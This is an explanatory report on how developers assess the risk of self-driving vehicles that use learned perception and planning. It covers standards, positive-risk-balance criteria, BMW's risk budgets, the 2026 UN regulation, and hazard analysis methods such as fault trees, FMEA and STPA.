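# Risk assessment of self-driving vehicles with learned perception and control

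## What a self-driving vehicle does and what its risk assessment covers

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. The vehicle's hardware and software that do the driving are together called the driving system ("automated driving system" in the standards). Before releasing the vehicle, its developer has to carry out a risk assessment, which means listing the ways the vehicle can fail, estimating how likely and how harmful each failure is, deciding how far the safeguards reduce the danger, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer continues the assessment after release, using experience on the road to correct the estimates.

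Self-driving vehicles already carry the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and they had covered more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025 (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*). BMW's more limited Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, while the person in the driver's seat looks at something else. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how BMW assesses the system.

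### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car's response has five steps:

- **Sensing.** Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves.
- **Perception.** Software turns the raw data into a description of the scene: a pedestrian, 50 metres ahead, walking from left to right.
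- **Prediction.** Software estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, allowing for the chance that they stop or turn back.
- **Planning.** Software chooses a path and a speed, in this case a stop short of the crossing.
- **Control.** Software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

The car covers 13.9 metres each second. If half a second passes before the brakes engage and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 0.5 × 13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres to stop. That leaves 27 metres, so perception could miss the pedestrian for almost two more seconds and the car would still stop in time. On a slippery road that allows only half the braking, this margin falls to about 0.8 seconds.

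Neural networks became standard in perception first. Engineers show the network many labelled examples of pedestrians, for instance, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Prediction now usually works this way too, and planning increasingly does. Sensing and control remain mostly conventional engineering.

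The steps are also becoming less separate. Tesla replaced its older code with an "end-to-end" design, in which a learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo no longer depends on handwritten rules, contrary to the common view, and cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns raw camera data directly into planned paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model for scenes that need more reasoning. In Tsui's diagram, both feed a third network, which outputs the car's own actions and its predictions about other road users, among other things. Waymo adds a check on correctness and safety while the car is driving.

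When the driving software is divided into separate steps, an assessor can easily measure each one. Werling and colleagues give a sample requirement that perception must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate the distance to within 1 metre. A tester can count how often a perception module violates this requirement. If one network does everything, the tester cannot measure perception this way unless the developers also train the network to output the objects it detects, which EMMA does.

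### Where the vehicle may drive, and who takes over

No current self-driving vehicle can drive everywhere. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, gives examples in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. One is a vehicle that may drive only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits of a domain can be imprecise. SAE International also describes a motorway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. It can handle a short faded stretch by following the map or the car in front, but has to call for help if the fading continues.

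The same document sorts driving automation into six levels, by who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, with no limit on the domain | System | System |

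Fallback is the response when a failure occurs or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. At Level 3, the system prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without anyone taking over, an action called the minimal risk manoeuvre. In one of SAE International's examples, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. In worse circumstances it may stop in its lane. The manoeuvre lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a danger. The risk assessment therefore has to cover the manoeuvre.

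Some Level 4 vehicles can also call a remote assistant, who might look through the cameras and confirm that an object in the road is an empty bag. The assistant only advises, while the system still drives and performs the fallback.

Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping assistant to show how much a risk assessment can depend on the human driver. The assistant can make the car leave its lane by turning the wheel harder than any driver could resist, or by letting the car drift. Engineers prevent the first failure by capping the steering force, which requires no cameras or neural network. They rely on the driver to correct drift, which the driver will probably do. One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours may therefore be acceptable, and test drives can demonstrate such a rate.

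Without the driver, nobody corrects the drift, and a gentle error can be as deadly as a violent one. Limiting the car's actions no longer helps much either, since the car may need to brake fully to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Safety now depends heavily on every component that detects danger or responds to it, including the learned ones. The tolerable failure rate also falls, to a level that road testing alone could confirm only with a large fleet and many years of driving. This applies to Level 3 as well, because a person who needs five seconds to take over would be too late to protect a pedestrian 50 metres away. At 60 km/h, the car covers 83 metres in that time.

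### Hazard, risk and the two kinds of cause

Assessors take most of their definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, such as failing to brake for an object in its path. A hazard hurts nobody on an empty road, so assessors pair it with a traffic situation, such as a pedestrian on a crossing, and call the pair a hazardous event.

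Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, if a hypothetical car fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 10 million hours, and half of those failures are fatal, the risk from this event is one death per 20 million hours. ISO calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. This definition doesn't include a numerical threshold, so someone has to set one.

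A malfunction, which is a departure from specified behaviour due to a hardware or software fault, may cause a hazardous event. For example, a camera's power supply fails, the image goes black, and the car keeps driving towards the crossing.

A self-driving vehicle can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. Suppose low sun shines into the camera and the network fails to detect a pedestrian because it was trained on few such images. The camera, computer and software are all working as specified. This dangerous limit of a fault-free system is called a performance insufficiency. The glare is its triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. ISO's example is the opposite error, a false detection, in which an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway.

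In a related case, the designers leave something out of the specification. If nobody wrote down that the car should slow for potholes, then hitting one at speed is not a malfunction, and, as Werling and colleagues point out, an analysis of malfunctions alone will produce no safeguard against it.

The main reason to distinguish faults from performance insufficiencies is that they have different remedies. An engineer who finds a fault can usually repair it, but there is no such repair for a perception system that misses a pedestrian. More training may make misses rarer, but Werling and colleagues note that no current perception system meets the 50-metre requirement with certainty, and intensive testing will always reveal violations. It therefore makes sense to estimate statistically how often a performance insufficiency leads to harm.

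ISO concedes that one could read these insufficiencies as a kind of systematic fault, but treats them separately because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues object that at Level 3 and above much of the development work is the same for both, and that running two frameworks adds effort and complexity. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the assessment procedure that ISO wrote for faults to the limitations of neural networks. The distinction seems worth keeping when engineers choose a remedy, but it matters much less when they add up the risk, because a pedestrian is in the same danger whether the cause is a fault or an insufficiency.

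Four sources of failure give assessors of learned driving systems particular trouble:

- **Failing sensors.** A camera, lidar or radar can break, or ice, dirt or glare can blind it, sometimes at the same moment as the sensor that should have covered for it.
- **Data drift.** Conditions change after training, so that the network meets vehicles, road layouts or weather unlike anything in its examples.
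- **Deliberate interference.** Someone sets out to mislead the system, for instance with a sticker that makes a network see an empty road where a vehicle stands.
- **Interaction of several vehicles.** Cars that are safe one at a time can block or mislead each other, and a fleet running the same software can fail all at once.

### What each standard covers

Suppose again that the car did not stop for the pedestrian. If a component broke, the relevant standard is ISO 26262 (second edition, December 2018), which covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict the safety requirements must be. If nothing broke, ISO 21448 (first edition, June 2022) applies. It covers performance insufficiencies and gaps in the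 specification, but not cyberattacks. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (first edition, August 2021), covers the risk of attack from a vehicle's first concept to its scrapping.

Two further documents apply to more than one of these causes. ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use machine learning. It came out in December 2024, although Pavlitska and colleagues date it to 2022. UL 4600, or UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its American publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, issued the third edition in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not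 sufficient".

Even together, the ISO documents do not fully explain how to translate an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate that a perception network must achieve. Werling and colleagues find that ISO 21448 recommends this translation for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 partly supports this finding, since it places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and refers the reader to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards. BMW developed its own statistical method for the translation. ISO's catalogue now lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so the gap may narrow. Companies follow all these standards voluntarily, but other rules are binding, including a UN regulation of June 2026.

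### The steps of an assessment

Developers differ a little over the order. BMW fixed its acceptable level of risk while defining the product, whereas ISO 21448 places that decision after the first look at hazards. Nor does anyone get through the list in one pass, because a bad result at a late step sends the team back to change the design or to narrow the operational design domain. The work runs roughly as follows:

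1. Describe the vehicle, its intended behaviour and its operational design domain.
2. State the acceptance criterion, the condition that the remaining risk must meet before release.
3. List the hazardous events, and find the malfunctions, performance insufficiencies, triggering conditions and attacks that could bring each one about.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each hazardous event would be.
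5. Choose safeguards, such as a second type of sensor or a minimal risk manoeuvre, and decide how much credit each one earns, meaning how far it lowers the estimated risk.
6. Test the vehicle in the scenarios already known to be dangerous, and search for dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.
7. Add up the residual risk, compare it with the acceptance criterion, set out the safety case and decide on release.
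8. Watch the vehicles on the road, and reopen the assessment when events there contradict it.

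## Setting the level of risk that will be accepted

To judge an estimate of risk, a developer needs something to compare it with. ISO uses the "absence of unreasonable risk", and lawmakers use the same idea. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) traces it through UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on automated driving systems. Both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the criterion to the system's own operational design domain. To apply the idea, the developer has to turn it into an acceptance criterion.

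ISO 21448 lists several rationales for accepting a risk. Each needs different data, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

| Rationale | Condition on the remaining risk | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum endogenous mortality | It adds little to the ordinary death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest | Death statistics for the target market |
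| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | It is no higher than that of a comparable, established system | The acceptance criteria of such systems |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | No reasonable further measure would lower it | Studies of which further safeguards are feasible |
| Positive risk balance | It is lower than the risk from human drivers | Human crash rates, and an estimate of how far the system improves on them |

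Positive risk balance has become the most prominent risk acceptance criterion for self-driving vehicles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) credits the idea to a German government ethics commission. In 2017 the commission wrote that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It would tolerate technically unavoidable risks as long as the overall balance was positive. The German car industry has followed this principle since.

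A criterion for acceptable risk can cover all of a vehicle's driving or a single kind of situation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls these criteria "global" and "scenario-based", and notes that checking a global one requires data from real operation. Before release, the developer can only estimate the overall risk from individual scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calculates this estimate by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then adding up the results over the whole operational design domain.

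### BMW's example, from accident statistics to risk budgets

Werling and colleagues work through a positive risk balance for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. They chose the numbers to illustrate the method, at some cost in realism, so nobody should read them as BMW's actual targets. In the example, a billion hours of manual driving produce 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The human rate of severe-or-worse injuries is therefore

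(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one in about 6.7 million hours. The example's text labels this level "slight injuries and higher", which is a mistake. The paper's own definition of the level is "severe or higher", and the sum leaves out the 750 slight injuries. Including them would give 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, six times as much.

The system has to beat the human rate with a margin, which the paper writes as

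k × (system's rate) < (human rate), with k greater than 1.

This must hold separately for injuries of any kind, severe-or-worse injuries and deaths. For instance, a safety factor k of 2 would limit the system to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries of any kind, 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe-or-worse injuries and 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

Engineers cannot design a camera or a braking function to a limit for the whole vehicle, so they split the limit into risk budgets, one for each hazardous event. Some events need almost no budget. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. If the car never reacted and always hit the tree, and one crash in ten caused a severe injury, severe injuries would occur at a rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.8% of the limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. In BMW's example, this risk is acceptable without any safeguard.

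Other events would use up the whole limit many times over if the car never reacted to them. In the example, the car meets a stopped vehicle that partly blocks its lane about once every 50 hours. If it never reacted, and one crash in ten were fatal, it would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. Werling and colleagues allot this event 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a fifth of the 5 × 10⁻⁹ above, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. Engineers can design for this rate, although they could never test it by waiting for two million such encounters.

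The budgets are provisional. If the car handles one hazard better than expected, the team can reassign the unused share to another hazard. If a budget requires a failure rate that seems unachievable, the team may drop the function, as in another of the paper's examples, where automatic lane changes are dropped. Narrowing the operational design domain this way usually lowers the risk a great deal. But it can also make the criterion stricter, because human drivers may crash less in the conditions that remain.

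### Which human driver?

The phrase "better than a human driver" does not specify the driver, the car or the road. A self-driving car could therefore do better in a comparison without driving especially well, because it has newer equipment and easier conditions. Koopman and Widen imagine a new self-driving car, with all the latest safety equipment, on empty city streets in fair weather. Its developer compares it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who also drives at dusk, in snow and on dangerous secondary roads, sometimes drunk.

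A risk target based on human death rates depends heavily on which roads the rates come from. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the safest. If a developer took its target from the dangerous roads but let its cars drive only on the Turnpike, the cars could kill people at more than four times the human rate for that road and still show a positive risk balance. The target also depends on the country. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for the United Kingdom.

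The benchmark can be an average driver or an attentive, sober one. Koopman and Widen treat this choice as a matter of policy, since no statistic can determine whether drunk drivers belong in the benchmark. BMW's illustrative figures include 150 severe-or-worse injuries in a billion hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired drivers account for 50 of those injuries but only 2% of the hours. The other drivers then cause 100 injuries in 980 million hours, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a third lower than the rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for all drivers.

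The types of crash have to match as well. BMW's method excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so a fair benchmark has to exclude the same collisions for human drivers. If they account for 40 of the remaining 100 injuries, the human rate falls again, to 6.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 40% of the original figure before the safety factor is applied.

The car's equipment can also hide a poor driving system. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. These cars are more dangerous with the driving system on than with a person driving. They call this a "risk subsidy" and cite Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature, in which early adopters had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. To detect a subsidy,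 the assessor needs crash data for people driving the same model with the same emergency braking.

Sources disagree about how large the safety factor should be. Koopman and Widen cite one study suggesting that people might tolerate a system four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one that was a hundred times as safe. They also cite Kalra and Groves, who argue that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment. The choice of benchmark can change the target by as much as a factor of four or five, so a safety factor means little unless the developer also states the benchmark.

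### Whether one figure for net harm is enough

Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient, partly for statistical reasons. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were reporting one to three million miles each, far too few to measure a death rate. Waymo's fleet has since passed 170 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths at the US average rate. Even over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a one-in-ten chance of causing no deaths (e⁻²·³ ≈ 0.10). Less severe crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, but it is uncertain how well they predict deaths. One faulty software update could also cause a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet, which an extrapolation from independent crashes would miss.

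The rest of their case would hold even with perfect data, because a total doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 10 deaths in a given number of hours, killing 8 vehicle occupants and 2 pedestrians. Over the same number of hours, a driving system causes 5 deaths, killing 1 occupant and 4 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrian deaths double. BMW's inequality sorts injuries only by severity, so this system would pass with any safety factor below 2. Koopman and Widen call such a shift "risk transfer" and expect the public to reject it, especially when it harms a vulnerable group. A 2020 European Commission ethics report also recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

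Koopman and Widen also care how the harm comes about. In another of their hypothetical cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a self-driving car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who did this would be negligent, and they want to hold the computer to the same standard.

Criteria for particular groups and behaviours would address these cases, but the two kinds need very different data. A limit on pedestrian deaths requires a benchmark for how often human drivers kill pedestrians, and it takes longer to verify than a limit on all deaths because there are fewer events to count. A limit on running stop signs is much easier to check because testers can count violations in simulation, on a track and on the road without waiting for injuries.

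The net figure is worth keeping as well. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgement, and that they translate directly into requirements for the safeguards. Risk budgets also require a total to divide. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* adds that road authorities want a result they can explain to politicians and the public, and proposes residual risk for this purpose.

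The main disagreement is over whether to deploy a vehicle that lowers total harm but fails one of the narrower criteria. Kalra and Groves would deploy it, because more people die with every month of delay. Koopman and Widen reply that people will object to a recurring kind of death that the developer could have prevented at reasonable cost. They seem right about the public reaction, but this does not show that delay would save more people. If the defect is cheap to fix, the developer can mostly avoid the dilemma by fixing it before release. A developer can also cap total harm and set further limits for particular groups and behaviours. Waymo, for example, judges a release against twelve criteria.

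### What the UN regulation requires

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum held two votes on identical requirements, because the rules come under two treaties with different members. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU states and Japan, the rules form UN Regulation No. 185, and a vehicle approved in one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, which the United States, China and Canada have joined, they form a Global Technical Regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this is a non-binding template that each country decides whether to write into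 its own law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an effective date roughly one month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

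The rules require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to support this in three main ways:

- **A safety case.** It must cover the system's operational design domain and draw on simulation, track tests and road tests.
- **An audited safety management system.** The company's procedures must cover safety from development until after deployment, with periodic independent audits inside and outside the company.
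- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer must watch the vehicles on the road, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. The rules set few fixed pass marks. The January 2026 draft, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the Forum in March that the rules rely more on the three elements above than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The changes made before the June vote were mostly editorial, though some affected fallback and data recording.

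Manufacturers are largely free to choose their own benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they define the competent and careful driver. They could use a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and the proposal treats none of these approaches as better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule with quite different targets.

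In comments to the US road safety regulator on the draft, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a hypothetical human driver is insufficient as a standard without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval authority examines the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports also warned that if the United States adopted the safety case without requiring independent assessment, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system was safe enough for public roads.

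## Finding the ways the vehicle can fail

An acceptance criterion limits the total risk, so the developer next has to find everything that could add to it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo sorts hazards into three overlapping groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the fleet, such as improperly secured cargo. Published guidance is least mature for behavioural hazards, which learned perception and planning also affect most.

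### Listing behaviour before causes

BMW's team first lists what the vehicle might do wrong, without specifying the cause. One entry might pair "the car brakes hard for no reason" with "another vehicle is following closely". That entry applies whether the braking results from a programming error, a flipped bit in memory or a mistake by a neural network. Werling and colleagues add that analysts cannot rule out any type of cause for most dangerous behaviours of a Level 3 system, so sorting by cause at this stage would help little.

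The team also leaves out conditions that only make the behaviour more likely. Rain may make the car brake too weakly, but in BMW's analysis it does not change what happens in the resulting collision, so the team can consider it later. This keeps the list manageable. A team with 40 traffic situations and 5 dangerous behaviours has 200 pairs. If it also distinguished 4 kinds of weather, 3 kinds of lighting and 5 types of cause, it would have 12,000 combinations.

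The shortcut of multiplying an average failure rate by an average injury rate can underestimate the risk when one condition affects both. Werling and colleagues give the example of trucks, which can be hard to track because of their length and which injure a car's occupants differently in a crash. If trucks are both harder to track and more harmful, the team assessing the vehicle has to use cautious estimates or give trucks their own entry.

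### Searching one blocked lane in three ways

A scenario from BMW's risk budgets shows how the search for causes works. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The vehicle ahead of the self-driving car steers around it, and the self-driving car must brake to avoid hitting it.

Werling and colleagues describe a simplified design to prevent this. The camera, lidar and radar each have their own software channel, which tracks objects and checks whether anything in the lane is closer than a safe distance. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one. A separate comfort function does the ordinary driving, and the emergency braking takes over only if that function responds too weakly. We also assume that all three channels share one reading of the car's speed and one estimate of where the lane runs.

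Fault tree analysis works down from the crash. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) defines it as a search for combinations of faults that can lead to an undesired event chosen in advance. Here the analyst puts "the car hits the stopped vehicle" at the top and works out what would be enough to cause it. Let C, L and R stand for a miss by the camera, lidar and radar channels, W for a wrong lane estimate and B for a brake failure. The tree then reduces to

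collision = (C and L) or (C and R) or (L and R) or W or B.

If only the camera channel misses the stopped vehicle, no harm results. A wrong lane estimate is enough to cause a failure by itself, because it would make all three channels place the stopped vehicle outside the lane. The lane estimate therefore needs a backup.

Werling and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the tree. Each event either happens or does not, so the tree cannot represent well a channel that detects the vehicle a little late, when the car would still hit it but more slowly. Fault trees can also handle common causes poorly. Radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so L and R are more likely to occur together than the tree suggests.

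Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military developed, works up from the components. The analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail and follows each failure through to the vehicle's behaviour. For example, the speed sensor might read 40 km/h when the car is doing 60. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop, but all three channels calculate 10. If it starts braking 10 metres from the stopped vehicle, it will hit it at about 45 km/h, even with no delay. Someone working down from the crash could easily overlook this failure, since every channel detected the vehicle.

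Working upwards also reveals hazards that the analyst wasn't looking for. If the component that counts the channels' requests sticks in the "brake" position, the car stops hard on an empty road, a hazard that wouldn't appear in a fault tree for hitting a stopped vehicle. But an analyst who considers one failure at a time tends to overlook combinations. Each channel's miss looks harmless because the other two channels outvote it, even though any two misses together cause the crash.

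Both searches start from something going wrong in a component. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Leveson and Thomas, also covers what *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) calls "unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components". The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. With braking, for example, the car might not brake when it should, brake when braking is dangerous, brake at the wrong moment, or brake for too short or too long a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each could happen.

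A self-driving car can brake too late even when nothing is broken. Suppose it is following another vehicle at 60 km/h with a gap of one second, or 17 metres. The vehicle ahead hides a stopped car and swerves only 10 metres before reaching it. The self-driving car now has 27 metres to stop, but with a half-second delay before braking it needs 31. The gap is too short because the designers chose it for a vehicle ahead that brakes rather than swerves.

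*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) rates STPA "strong" at finding interactions and hazards that occur without a fault, and rates fault trees and failure mode analysis "weak". It also rates STPA's cost as high and the other two methods' cost as low. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not results from teams that tried each method on the same system. An experienced analyst might well include the swerving vehicle in a fault tree. The methods differ mainly in which questions the analyst has to consider, which seems a good reason to use all three. ISO 26262 already requires developers to combine top-down and bottom-up analysis.

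### Failure modes from perception to braking

Searches like these produce entries such as those below. Several of the causes come from Kou and colleagues, Werling and colleagues, and Pavlitska and colleagues.

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Late detection | Software struggles to separate a stationary vehicle from the background | Brakes too late |
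| Perception | Missed object | Training data contain few examples of small debris | Drives into the debris |
| Perception | Wrong class | A person pushing a bicycle looks unlike the training examples | Expects the wrong movement and fails to give way |
| Perception | False obstacle | The network outputs a physically implausible object | Brakes hard for nothing, with traffic behind |
| Perception and map | Misread road rule | The map lacks a temporary speed limit | Drives too fast through roadworks |
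| Prediction | Wrong predicted path | Training data cover few complex lane changes | Leaves no room for a vehicle that cuts in |
| Planning | Unsafe plan despite correct perception | Training rewarded fast cruising more than safe merging | Merges into a gap that is too small |
| Computing | Delayed computation | A fast-changing scene overloads the computer | Reacts to where others were, not where they are |
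| Control | Late execution | The brake command arrives late | Starts an emergency stop too late |
| Control | Wrong braking on a slippery road | The system assumes more grip than the tyres have | Slides, or stops beyond the planned point |

Misclassifying an object can be as dangerous as missing it, but a test that checks only for detection would count a misclassified object as a success. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the official investigation, which found that the system detected her about six seconds before the collision. Its classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the software never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her.

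A slippery road can cause both the original manoeuvre and the fallback to fail. Werling and colleagues describe a car designed to brake to a stop if its steering control fails. If ice has impaired the steering, it will also impair the braking, so the car may crash while trying to stop.

The list of possible failures needs separate entries for planning, even though perception gets most of the attention. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a vehicle meeting hazards at intersections. In the model, the failures that most affect overall safety are bad responses to hazards that the vehicle detected correctly and on time. Perception failures are rare in the model, so they lead to few crashes even when the planner copes poorly with them. This result depends on the assumed rates and could reverse for a vehicle with worse perception.

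### Finding the conditions that trigger a failure

After the first pass, BMW's team returns to the conditions it left out. Specialists list everything that might affect each uncertain quantity, such as the distance at which the lidar channel detects a stopped vehicle. They take the range of each factor from the operational design domain. Engineers then vary the factors on a test track, using dummy targets, and record the raw sensor data so they can run later software versions on the same drives. Werling and colleagues call this factor screening. They prefer "influence factor" to ISO's "triggering condition" because many factors vary by degree instead of being present or absent.

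Werling and colleagues use the partly blocked lane to compare two ways of arranging such an experiment. The team wants to know what affects one channel's detection distance, and tests a low and a high value of four factors:

- how far the stopped vehicle is offset to the side (0.5 or 1.5 metres);
- how far it is turned (0 or 30 degrees);
- the self-driving car's speed (29 or 61 km/h);
- rainfall (0 or 3 mm per hour).

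The team first changes one factor at a time. It tests one set-up with every factor low, then four more that each raise a different factor, and repeats each set-up 20 times, for 100 runs in total. It finds that offset and speed matter, while orientation and rain probably don't.

The team then tries a factorial design, which covers all 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With 6 repeats of each, this takes 96 runs. Offset and speed matter again, but so does orientation, and its effect depends on speed.

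The data are simulated, so it is possible to check which answer is right. Werling and colleagues generated each detection distance y from

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise,

where x₁ is offset, x₂ is orientation and x₃ is speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. Rain has no effect. The two terms that contain orientation add up to −2x₂(1 + x₃). At low speed, x₃ is −1 and they cancel exactly. At high speed they come to −4x₂, so turning the vehicle from 0 to 30 degrees shortens the detection distance by 8 units. The one-at-a-time runs tested orientation only at low speed, where there was nothing to find, and more repeats would not have helped.

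The factorial design also gives more precise estimates. Each factor is low in half of the 96 runs and high in the other half, so every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. In the one-at-a-time design, the estimate for a factor comes from only 40 runs, the 20 with that factor raised and the 20 with everything low. The factorial confidence intervals are therefore about a third narrower.

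The example is evidence about experimental design, not about real sensors. In the formula, detection distance grows with speed, the opposite of what the specialists in the example expected. Real screening also involves more factors, and 10 factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore test only some combinations, assuming that a few factors and simple interactions account for most of the effect. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it could cause them to miss a danger that arises only when three or four conditions occur together. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping a weak factor if it affects several sensors, because it could make them fail together.

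### Good perception scores and dangerous driving

A vehicle with a high perception score may still detect some objects dangerously late or miss them entirely, because the score usually averages over many objects and images, and the danger may lie in a few of them.

Suppose a stopped car is in view for 10 seconds, the camera takes 10 images a second, and the network misses the car in 10 of the 100 images, a detection rate of 90%. If the misses are scattered, software that tracks objects over time can fill the gaps. If all 10 are consecutive, the network doesn't detect the car for a second, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres.

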